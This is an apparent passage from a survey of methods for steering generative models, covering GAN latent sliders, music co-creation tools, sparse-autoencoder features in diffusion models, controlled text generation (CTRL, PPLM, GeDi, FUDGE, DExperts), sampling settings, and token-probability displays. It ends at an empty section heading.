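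This direction comes from a probe, a classifier whose directions steer language models poorly. It probably works better here because the generator's 512 input numbers are independent of one another. With no shared noise to cancel, the classifier should find a direction close to the average difference between the two groups.

The main difficulty is *entanglement*, where moving one control also changes other properties. For a generator trained on celebrity portraits, the 2019 paper reports an overlap of 0.38 between the directions for age and eyeglasses, where 0 means the directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same. Each step towards old age is therefore also 0.38 of a step towards glasses.

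Suppose a face without glasses has a reading of −0.5 along the glasses direction, where anything above 0 means glasses. Two steps along the age direction raise that reading by 2 × 0.38 = 0.76, to 0.26, and the face now wears glasses. The remedy, which Shen and colleagues call conditional manipulation, is to subtract the overlapping part from the age direction:

n′ = n_age − 0.38 · n_glasses

The new direction is at right angles to the glasses direction, so moving along it ages the face without changing the glasses reading. Each step raises the age reading by about 14% (0.38²) less than a step along the old direction.

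| Edit | Change in age reading | Glasses reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.50 |
| 2 steps along the age direction | +2.00 | +0.26 |
| 2 steps along the conditional direction | +1.71 | −0.50 |
| 2.34 steps along the conditional direction | +2.00 | −0.50 |

Edited faces don't follow this arithmetic exactly. When Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 faces from the celebrity generator and scored them again, ageing a face barely changed its glasses score on average, but adding glasses made it look much older. Most faces probably start far from the glasses boundary, so a small drift doesn't carry them across it, whereas apparent age changes a little with every step.

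This remedy does not always work, because even directions at right angles can fail to give separate controls. StyleGAN, a later type of generator, first converts z into a second code, w, and draws the picture from that. In w, the age and glasses directions are almost at right angles, so there is little to subtract, yet ageing a face can still add glasses. According to the 2019 paper, this happens because the network learned an age direction that already included glasses.

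### Naming the controls afterwards

InterFaceGAN can find only attributes that someone thought to label. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) finds directions without labels and lets a person name them afterward. It draws many random codes, converts each to w, and applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction becomes a slider that starts at 0. The user moves a slider, watches how the picture changes, and types in a name.

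Across the models tested, only about the first 20 components changed viewpoint or layout. For StyleGAN2, the first 100 were enough to describe a picture's overall look, and the other 412 made subtle changes. Many components mixed several properties, but StyleGAN's design makes it possible to separate some of them, because every layer receives its own copy of w and an edit can change only some of the copies. In a face model, one of the largest components mixed head rotation with gender, and applying it to only the first three layers gave a much purer rotation.

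Some sliders still changed more than one thing. Making a car "sporty" put it on an open road, while a "family" car appeared in woods or city streets, plausibly because advertisers photograph cars that way. The open road is a fault for a user who wants only a sportier car, but it is useful to someone checking what a model learned from its training photos. Other sliders had little or no effect on certain pictures. "Wrinkles" aged adults but had no real effect on a child, and lipstick hardly showed on men. The evidence consists of example pictures, and the researchers picked out the useful directions by hand, so it's unclear how often other people would give the same slider the same name.

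### One channel at a time

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) found cleaner controls one step further into StyleGAN2, where the network converts w into a separate number for each channel of each layer. Each number sets how strongly its channel contributes. A generator that produces 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images has 9,088 of these numbers. Changing one of them affects a single channel, while changing one entry of w affects every channel in a layer.

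To compare the spaces, researchers recorded the codes behind 500,000 generated faces and trained models to predict 31 attributes from those codes. Disentanglement is high when each number in a code affects at most one attribute, and completeness is high when each attribute depends on at most one number. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| z, the random input | 0.31 | 0.21 |
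| w, StyleGAN2's second code | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| StyleSpace, one number per channel | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Of the 6,048 channels that don't merely adjust colour, 1,871 consistently affected one region of the face or clothing. For example, four channels for the ear separately controlled its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

Finding the channel for a given attribute takes only 10 to 30 example portraits, compared with InterFaceGAN's 20,000. The method favors channels whose values in the examples are both far from normal and consistent, scoring each by its average distance from normal divided by its variation among the examples. A channel whose values average 3 standard deviations above normal and vary by 0.5 scores 3/0.5 = 6, while one that averages 1 and varies by 2 scores 0.5. In tests on smiles, sideburns and grey hair, a correct channel was among the top five more than 92%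 of the time when the method used 20 examples and searched only channels for the relevant region.

Sixteen of 26 attributes had at least one clean channel. "Young" had none, but there were separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and eyeglasses. These separate channels are the best fix for the faulty age slider. Someone who wants an older face now has to decide what "older" should include, and can add wrinkles without adding glasses.

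Wu and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed attributes it should have left alone. When they edited gender, grey hair and lipstick, their channels caused smaller unwanted changes than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN did. The measurement relies on classifiers that have learned the same correlations as the generators, so a grey-hair classifier, for instance, can miss grey hair on a woman. The researchers therefore used changes in the classifier's score instead of its yes-or-no output. Real photographs remained difficult to edit. Fitting the channel values directly to a photo reproduced it most accurately but gave the least natural pictures after editing, so they combined two fitting methods.

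### Music

The same arithmetic works on melodies. MusicVAE, which Google researchers introduced in *A Hierarchical Latent Vector Model for Learning Long-Term Structure in Music* (2018), is a variational autoencoder, like the network behind the font tool. It compresses a passage of music into a latent vector and rebuilds the passage from it. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017, later updated), a survey, describes edits much like the font tool's, such as averaging the vectors of examples with a high density of notes and adding the result to an existing melody. The MusicVAE researchers also tested directly for entanglement by applying each attribute vector to 16-bar melodies and measuring the change in every attribute, including those they hadn't meant to alter.

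*Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen and colleagues, 2020) examines whether such controls help people compose. The researchers first watched beginners work with a popular musical AI. The beginners felt overwhelmed by the amount of music it produced and frustrated by its unpredictable results. The researchers then built Cococo, a web editor based on Coconet, a model that fills in missing notes in four-part music. "Voice lanes" limit generation to one part, such as the soprano or bass. One slider sets how closely the new notes resemble an existing passage, and semantic sliders push the music to be happier or sadder, or more conventional or more surprising.

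Twenty-one novices composed with Cococo and with a conventional version of the editor. Louie, Coenen and colleagues (2020) report in *Cococo*, a shorter paper on the project, that the tools increased users' control, self-efficacy and sense of creative ownership. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Music Generation* (2020) notes that this ownership was relative to the AI, so participants felt the piece was more their own work and less the model's. Magenta, Google's project on machine learning in music and art, stresses that composing bit by bit let people control and understand each part better than when the model wrote everything at once.

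These are participants' own reports about a bundle of tools, so the semantic sliders may explain only part of what they describe. The sliders change the probabilities with which the model chooses notes, rather than moving a latent vector. The steering tools in *Expressive Communication* (2021), a later study of novice composers, are further removed from the model's internals. The program generates music, scores each chunk with simple formulas for musical qualities, and discards what doesn't fit the user's setting. In both cases, users see sliders with musical names. Beginners seem to benefit from small steps and meaningful controls, whether or not the controls act on the model's internals.

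Researchers have since steered text-to-music models through their activations too, for example by training probes to detect drums and shifting the activations along the probes' directions during generation.

### Sliders for models that take prompts

The face and scene generators took no text, so their sliders had no prompt to conflict with. Text-to-image diffusion models do take a prompt. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the user's description. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion took around 50 steps, while SDXL Turbo needs one to four.

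Concept Sliders, a 2023 method from a group that included David Bau, adds a slider to such models by slightly changing their weights. The researchers train a small add-on from opposing prompts or pictures, such as a young person and an old one, and the slider sets how strongly the add-on applies. During training, they can also choose properties to hold steady while the slider moves, which serves the same purpose as conditional manipulation.

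Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, instead applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to SDXL Turbo. The text prompt influences the picture through 11 blocks of the network, and they chose the four with the most effect. For each block, they trained an SAE with 5,120 features on 384 million activations, one for every position on a 16 × 16 grid for each of 1.5 million prompts. One block mostly affected composition, another details, and another style.

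Their app, SAEPaint, lets a user choose a feature and paint it onto part of the picture while the model is generating it:

Δ′ = Δ + a · M · f

Here Δ is the block's contribution at one position, f is the feature's direction, a is the strength, and M is 1 inside the painted area and 0 outside. GANPaint overwrites a chosen set of units, while SAEPaint adds a direction to whatever is already there. The interpretability company Goodfire later released a public canvas that let people paint with SDXL Turbo features.

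The features also worked without retraining in SDXL, the larger model from which SDXL Turbo derives. SDXL processes each step twice, with and without the prompt, and amplifies the difference. Adding a feature to both passes makes its effects counteract each other, so the researchers added it to one pass and subtracted it from the other. An SAE trained on one layer of Flux-schnell, a newer model with a different design, also gave usable controls.

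To measure the effect, Surkov and colleagues made 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. They generated both pictures from the same noise, took the features active on the animal in one, and transferred them to the other. A good transfer makes the edited picture match the other prompt more closely and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. SAE features allowed finer-grained transfers than single neurons or ordinary activation steering. The "detail" block was best for adding, deleting or changing objects, and the "style" block was best for colour, background and style.

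The benchmark compares one internal method with another, though, and every target in it comes from a prompt that a user could have typed. It can't show that painting with features works better than writing a prompt. The case for these tools is stronger for edits that are hard to put into words, such as a creature partway between the two animals, or a texture in one corner at half strength.

These features may be more useful to developers than to users. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from diffusion models, so that a user's prompt can no longer produce those concepts.

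### Why pictures suited sliders, and what people use now

People can judge an edited picture at a glance. GANSpace depends on this, since its users have to see what a slider does before they can name it. Many visual properties are also gradual, so a slider's intermediate positions make sense. A head can turn a little further, or hair can become slightly greyer. Small errors often don't matter. If a tree comes out with an odd branch, the user can undo the edit or try again, and GANPaint keeps a list of edits for this purpose. Errors do matter when the result has to stay faithful to the original, as in a portrait where a strong edit turns the sitter into someone else.

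These advantages haven't made internal sliders the usual way to edit pictures. Most people who generate images in 2026 type a description, often adding a reference image or marking the region to change. The best-known sliders of this kind in mass-market software came with Photoshop's Smart Portrait filter in 2020, which let users adjust a person's smile or apparent age. Otherwise, they seem to be used mainly in research demonstrations and by hobbyists who run open models and share Concept Sliders as small files. Typed requests are more flexible because people can ask for anything they can describe, while each slider changes one property that somebody has already found. The region brush is still in use, though users now usually pair it with a typed request.

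Sliders work less well for text than for images or music. There is often no word halfway between two others, and a reader may need to read several paragraphs to notice that turning up one quality has changed another.

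## Steering text with control codes and attribute classifiers, 2017–2021

In April 2017, researchers at OpenAI reported that one neuron in a language model tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and that overwriting its value changed the tone of the model's output.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, which in English is nearly always the next character. As it reads, the network keeps a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, called units. They then trained a simple classifier to judge sentiment from those units, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and a threshold on just one of them sorted 92.30% of a test set of film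 reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096.

Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step to see whether it also affected the text the model generated. At +1, the model generated praise for hammocks and well-fitting trousers. At −1, it generated complaints about broken products, though some of these reviews also contained praise. Radford and colleagues suggested that this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed a handful of samples and didn't measure how reliably the method controlled sentiment.

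OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, called the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment and predicted that other large networks trained to predict what comes next would also learn interpretable features. If so, a person might control a model by finding the right unit for each property. But this model was trained only on reviews, where sentiment is unusually useful for predicting the next word, and it performed worse on other kinds of text. Most neurons that researchers have examined since don't match a single property as neatly, as the polysemantic examples from Bricken and colleagues show.

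In the methods that followed, researchers chose a property without needing to find such a unit. They then either trained the model to respond to a label for that property or used a second model to detect it.

### Control codes

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, took the first route. Their model, built at Salesforce, has 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a *control code* naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror (a Reddit forum). CTRL learned to predict each token from the code, c, as well as from the tokens before it:

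P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c)

When the model was given the opening "A knife", it wrote a scene with a screaming woman and a spider if the code was Horror, and a satisfied customer's comments if the code was Reviews. Another code set the review's star rating. Web addresses, including invented ones, also worked as codes. An address about a US president meeting the British prime minister produced a story about Bush, Obama or Trump, depending on whether the date in the address was 2007, 2014 or 2018.

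The codes also let people inspect the model. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) · P(c), so the model can rank sources c by how likely each is given a text x. The rankings were fragile. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed its ranking.

Keskar and colleagues wanted a more explicit and intuitive interface between people and language models. Their fixed list of codes was explicit, but users could choose only codes that the developers had put into the training data, and they could not adjust how strongly a code applied.

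### PPLM: updating activations at every token

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left the language model (GPT-2, with 345 million parameters) unchanged and attached a small attribute model to it. The attribute model was a list of words for topics and a probe for sentiment, which is a classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. Their method, PPLM, changes H, the stored activations from earlier tokens that the language model uses to predict the next one.

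Before each new token, PPLM runs the model and scores how likely the text is to have the desired attribute, a. It then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, g, which is the change to H that would raise the log of that score fastest, and takes a step in that direction:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ΔH is the total change so far, α is the step size, and γ controls how strongly the method evens out large and small gradients. After 3 to 10 steps, the model recomputes the next-token distribution from H + ΔH and samples a token. PPLM calculates a new direction for every token, unlike ordinary activation steering, which adds one fixed direction throughout.

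Without constraints, PPLM would find activations that satisfy the classifier but produce nonsense. It therefore penalizes changes that move the next-token distribution far from the original, then blends the two distributions before sampling. Dathathri and colleagues described the attribute strengths as "control knobs", and setting them to zero gives the original GPT-2.

Raters judged 11.1% of GPT-2's texts to be on a requested topic, compared with 46.9% after PPLM's updates. Fluency fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. For sentiment, the updates raised accuracy from 19.3% to 39.6% but cut fluency from 3.54 to 2.79. Generating several ordinary GPT-2 texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest was about as accurate (41.5%) and did not reduce fluency. Combining the two techniques gave the highest sentiment accuracy, 73.7%.

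### Reweighting the next token

Dathathri and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, which leaves activations alone and raises the output probabilities of suitable words. Raters found fewer of its texts on topic (35.7% against 47.8% for PPLM), and the researchers concluded that shifting activations works better. Two later methods cast doubt on this by reweighting more carefully. Both use Bayes' rule:

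P(next token | text, a) ∝ P(next token | text) · P(a | text + next token)

For each candidate token, a classifier estimates how likely the text is to have attribute a if that token comes next. Multiplying this estimate by the language model's ordinary prediction for that token, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the new distribution.

Suppose the text so far is "Do you", the attribute is formality, and there are only three candidates:

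| Next token | Model's probability | Classifier's "formal" score | Product | New probability | New probability, score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| prefer | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| wanna | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

"Prefer" overtakes "want", although the model gave it a much lower probability. The last column shows the effect of giving the classifier more weight by raising its score to a power. A higher power steers the text more strongly, and a power of 0 restores the model's own probabilities.

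The practical difficulty is getting a score for every candidate quickly. An ordinary classifier must run once per candidate, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, solved this with a small language model that, like CTRL, had learned control codes. They ran it twice on the text, once with the code for the desired attribute and once with its opposite. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and Bayes' rule converts each pair of probabilities into a classifier score:

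P(c | text) = P(c) · P(text | c) / (P(c) · P(text | c) + P(c̄) · P(text | c̄))

Here c is the desired code and c̄ its opposite. The comparison also cancels biases that appear under both codes. For example, a small model trained on film reviews will favour "cinematic" under both, so the comparison does not raise that word's probability.

Krause and colleagues compared CTRL, PPLM and GeDi by asking for positive or negative continuations of book openings. Raters thought that about 30% of CTRL's continuations resembled Amazon reviews, the source of its rating codes. GeDi's guide model was trained on film reviews, but its continuations still read like a book, and GeDi controlled tone slightly more strongly than PPLM. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM and 0.060 for the unguided model.

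*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) kept a separate lightweight classifier and saved time by scoring only the model's 200 most likely next tokens. Its main change was to train the classifier on unfinished texts, each labelled by whether the complete text had the attribute, so that it learned to predict whether a text *will* have it. In one test, the model had to finish a couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". Seven syllables into the line, it wrote "pretty" before "clear", so the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable instead of the eighth.

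On PPLM's own topic task, raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. Fluency scores were 4.16 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. FUDGE generated the full set in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. The earlier reweighting method had probably failed because it considered only the next word. Yang and Klein noted that a strength setting would be trivial to add, but they left it out because it would depart from Bayes' rule.

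### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classifier altogether. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the desired attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite one (the anti-expert), then combined the logits of all three models:

new probabilities = softmax(z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻))

DExperts adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the base model's logits z, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the expert and anti-expert and α is the strength. This is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α and rescaling. If a formal expert gave "prefer" a probability of 0.3 and an informal anti-expert gave it 0.1, the ratio would be 3, and a strength of 2 would multiply the token's weight by nine. Before making this adjustment, DExperts discards very unlikely words, based on the base model's probabilities.

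For toxicity, both extra models learned from online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Liu and colleagues gave each method 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it was slow) and generated 25 continuations of each prompt. In the table, perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so a high value suggests less fluent writing.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
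|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.276 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.334 |

An automatic classifier judged toxicity, and such classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities. Human raters saw a smaller benefit. When they compared pairs of texts, they chose the DExperts text as less toxic 10% more often than the GPT-2 text, and found the two equally fluent. The results differ partly because the table uses the worst of 25 texts, while the raters saw one from each model.

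Steering sentiment reduced fluency more. At a strength of 3.2, DExperts raised the share of positive continuations after neutral prompts from 50% to 94%, but perplexity rose from 29 to 46. After prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, only 36% of DExperts' continuations were positive. Sentiment and fluency traded off smoothly across many strengths, and Liu and colleagues suggested that users could choose their own balance, since a marketing pitch needs more enthusiasm than a friendly chatbot. They also tried rewriting existing sentences, with mixed results. A complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which is positive but no longer mentions the food or the staff.

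PPLM's failure to reduce toxicity here is hard to reconcile with its original evaluation, in which it cut toxic output after deliberately provocative prompts from 63.6% to 4.6%. The two evaluations used different prompts, classifiers and settings, a common problem in the field. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested 12 systems under the same conditions, including CTRL, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts. Their results differed substantially from the published ones and were mostly worse.

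### Why prompts took over

GPT-2 could only continue text. If a user typed "Make this more positive", it would carry on from that sentence as though it came from a web page. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on requests paired with good responses, let users control a model's output by typing a request.

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared the two approaches on open models that were current then. The prompt was one plain sentence added to the task, and they made no attempt to refine it. Online workers rated each text from 1 to 10. These are the scores for the Mistral models:

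| Method | Non-toxic | Fluency | Positive | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no control | 6.48 | 7.49 | 7.26 | 7.60 |
| Base model with DExperts | 7.22 | 7.15 | 7.39 | 6.84 |
| Base model with FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.68 | 7.63 | 7.25 |
| Instruction-tuned model with FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.61 | 7.49 | 7.10 |
| Instruction-tuned model with a prompt | 7.86 | 7.66 | 8.11 | 7.44 |
| A person (Ashok) | 7.92 | 7.54 | 8.04 | 7.48 |

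The margins of error are about 0.4 for toxicity and 0.5 for sentiment, so no single gap between prompting and FUDGE is decisive. But prompting did better across the datasets and tasks tested, and it matched human performance on most questions of style. It did worse on structural demands that people meet easily, such as writing exactly five words. All these models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

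Prompting was also much less work. FUDGE and DExperts needed labelled examples and another trained model for each new attribute, while anyone could type a request for a style that nobody had collected data on. CTRL's codes had been a step towards prompting, because they were also words placed before the text.

### What survived

The logit arithmetic of DExperts lives on in contrastive decoding, which compares a strong model with a weak one instead of a good one with a bad one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule as choosing the token with the highest value of

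log P(token | strong model) − log P(token | weak model)

The weak model tends towards generic phrases and repetition, so subtracting its predictions leaves more of what only the strong model has learned. Subtraction alone could pick an absurd word that has a probability of one in a million under the strong model and one in a billion under the weak model. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the strong model is at least a set fraction of its top token's. It requires no further training, but running two models roughly doubles the computation. SDXL uses similar arithmetic to combine its two passes, with and without the prompt.

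The strength setting also reappears in activation steering, including steering with sparse autoencoder features. Some model providers offer a cruder form, logit bias, which adds a fixed number to a chosen token's logit. In the evaluations of PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, though, people rated finished texts and never operated the setting, so those studies can't show whether adjusting it helps someone get the text they want or teaches them anything about the model.

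Researchers have recently returned to these methods to control properties that vary by degree. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) uses FUDGE's formula to control how difficult a chatbot's language is for learners. It needs a specially trained predictor because ordinary classifiers judge finished texts. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) recommends the same approach for writing headlines that arouse curiosity without becoming clickbait. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) presents a method that intervenes on logits and compares it with prompting, GeDi and DExperts. It notes that the last two must run extra models at every step.

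A model's operator can also use such methods without telling users, the concern of *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026). The paper groups PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE with activation steering as ways to change a model's behaviour substantially without changing its weights. A person reading the output would not see which control was applied or how strongly.

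## Temperature, logit bias and token-probability displays

While researchers were training classifiers to reweight a model's next words, companies gave developers and some ordinary users simpler settings that also change the probabilities of the next word. The best known is temperature, which was a slider in OpenAI's Playground and Google AI Studio, the companies' websites for trying out models. The Playground could also colour each word of the output by its probability. By late 2026, the leading providers had withdrawn most of these settings from their newest models.

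### Five settings on one distribution

Suppose a model is continuing "This morning the sky was" and has only four candidates: "blue" (0.50), "clear" (0.30), "grey" (0.15) and "falling" (0.05).

*Temperature*, T, divides every logit z before the softmax:

p′ᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. If "blue" is 10 times as likely as "falling" at T = 1, it is 100 times as likely at T = 0.5 and only about 3 times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

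Three other settings delete unlikely candidates and rescale the rest. *Top-k* keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most likely token and stops once the running total reaches p. *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction m of the favourite's:

pᵢ ≥ m · p_max

Adding a *logit bias* of b to a token's logit multiplies that token's weight by e^b. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a range for b from −100, which in effect bans the token, to 100, which forces it.

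| Setting | blue | clear | grey | falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.2 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Logit bias of +2 on "falling" | 0.379 | 0.227 | 0.114 | 0.280 |

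Top-p and min-p keep the same tokens here, but they differ when there are many unlikely candidates. If one token has a probability of 0.50 and fifty others have 0.01 each, top-p at 0.9 keeps the most likely token and forty of the others, while min-p at 0.2 keeps only the most likely token. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens regardless of the shape of the distribution. With k = 2, it keeps two tokens whether the second has a probability of 0.49 or 0.0001.

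*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) recommends min-p for generating creative text at high temperatures without losing coherence. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed that paper's human ratings and found that min-p had no advantage over older settings in quality, diversity or the balance between them. If raters can't tell these settings apart, most users probably gain little from choosing between them.

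### Randomness and meaning

None of these settings uses any information about what the words mean. Someone who wants a gloomier description would want "grey" to be more likely. A temperature of 2 makes it more likely, but raises the probability of "falling" by a larger factor, only because "falling" was less likely to begin with. It would also make a misspelling or a wrong date more likely. A control for gloominess has to raise the probability of "grey" at this point in the text and "drizzle" at another, which is why PPLM and GeDi rescored the text at every token.

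Logit bias targets particular words, but it applies the same adjustment in every context. A bias of +2 on "falling" multiplies its odds by about seven, even in sentences where the word makes no sense. Banning "blue" leaves "azure" available, and often "Blue" as well, since tokenizers usually treat the capitalized word as a different token. Logit bias works best when only the choice of token matters, as in a yes-or-no classifier, where a developer can add 100 to the logits of "yes" and "no" and ask for a single token.

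The effects of temperature also accumulate over a long text. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each token of making a mistake that ruins its reasoning. It then has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without one. If a higher temperature doubles the chance of a mistake to 0.2% per token, the chance of getting through falls to about 14%. A temperature that adds welcome variety to a short poem can therefore be too high for a long calculation.

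A newsletter for developers, *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want*, argues that disappointing output almost always comes from problems in the prompt, such as missing context or ambiguous instructions. It offers no data, but part of its argument follows from how the two settings work. They only adjust the probabilities the model already assigns to tokens, so they can't supply a fact or requirement that the user left out.

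### Colouring text by how predictable it is

Token probabilities can also help people inspect a text. Interfaces usually report the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called *log-probabilities*, so 0.50 becomes −0.69 and 0.05 becomes −3.00. The log-probabilities of all the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text.

In *GLTR* (2019), Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush presented a tool that uses a language model's token probabilities to help people spot machine-written text. It runs a passage through a model such as GPT-2 and shows how each word ranked among the model's predictions. Words in the top 10 appear in green, the top 100 in yellow, the top 1,000 in red, and lower-ranked words in purple. The method works because text generators usually sample with settings that favor likely words. If a generator uses top-k sampling with k = 40, it never picks a word ranked below 40th,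 so a reader with the same model sees only green and yellow. People choose unlikely words more often, so their writing shows more red and purple.

The researchers tested the tool on 35 students, who had 90 seconds to judge whether each paragraph was real or fake. They were right 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them. All the students judged the uncoloured paragraphs first, so practice might explain part of the gain, although nobody told them which answers were right. The online demo had 30,000 page views in its first month.

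These figures date from the GPT-2 period. *DeepTrust* (2022) notes that the tool does worse on text from models it doesn't run, because it relies on predicting what the generator would have written. Gehrmann and colleagues expected trouble if a generator deliberately picked unlikely words, though they thought human readers might recognize such text by its incoherence.

Automatic detectors still use predictability, with corrections. Binoculars, a 2024 method, compares how improbable a text is under one model with how improbable that model's predictions are under another. Its developers reported that it caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts. But people can also write predictably. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, largely because the essays used common words.

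Experienced readers may no longer need GLTR's colours to spot machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use chatbots for writing to judge 300 articles, half of them by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong on only one article. They relied on vocabulary typical of models and on structure, which a display of single-word ranks wouldn't show. Later models write differently, so this result may not hold for them, but GLTR's 72% detection rate is even less likely to hold.

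### Highlighting code that may be wrong

A programmer who accepts a suggestion from a code-completion tool needs to know which parts to check. The obvious approach is to highlight the tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested whether highlighting tokens in code completions helps programmers, in a pre-registered study with 30 participants. They compared plain completions, completions with the least probable tokens highlighted, and completions highlighting the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer was most likely to edit. Highlighting predicted edits led to faster work and more targeted edits, and participants preferred it. Highlighting by probability had no benefit over plain completions.

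The difference makes sense because an improbable token isn't necessarily one a programmer would want to change. A variable name might be improbable only because the model could just as well have chosen `total`, `result` or `output`, and a programmer has no reason to check it. Predicted edits reflect what programmers want to change, but they are harder to obtain. Someone has to collect data on edits and train another model, whereas the original model already computes the probabilities as it generates the output.

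The study is small and is about code, where there are many acceptable ways to write the same thing. Participants also asked for explanations of the highlights, to help them find the underlying bug. Vasconcelos and colleagues had given them a display without a control, and they wanted to set the threshold at which highlighting starts.

### When a probability misleads

Uncertainty about wording, as with the variable name, also occurs in ordinary prose. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France would answer "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "The capital is Paris" with 0.2 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The answers naming Paris have a total probability of 0.9, but no single answer has more than 0.4.

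*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, corrects for this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and measuring the spread across groups. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

H is about 1.85 bits for the four separate answers and about 0.47 bits for the two groups, Paris (0.9) and Lyon (0.1). The second value is a much better measure of the model's uncertainty about the fact. However, grouping takes more computation because the system must generate several answers and use another model to compare them.

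High probabilities can mislead as well. A model that generates a reference to a nonexistent book may give the author's first name a low probability, then give the surname, title and publisher high probabilities because each follows from the text before it. A display would colour the first name as doubtful and the rest of the false reference as safe.

Training after the initial stage can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on an exam-style benchmark before the further training that made it a usable assistant, and much less so afterwards. That training rewards answers people like and doesn't require the model's probabilities to match how often it is right.

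Damage to a model's calibration is sometimes easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, found that recomputing a trained assistant's probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely restored its calibration on multiple-choice questions. With two options, this lowers an overconfident probability of 0.99 to about 0.86. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of questions with known answers.

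### Telling users how sure the model is

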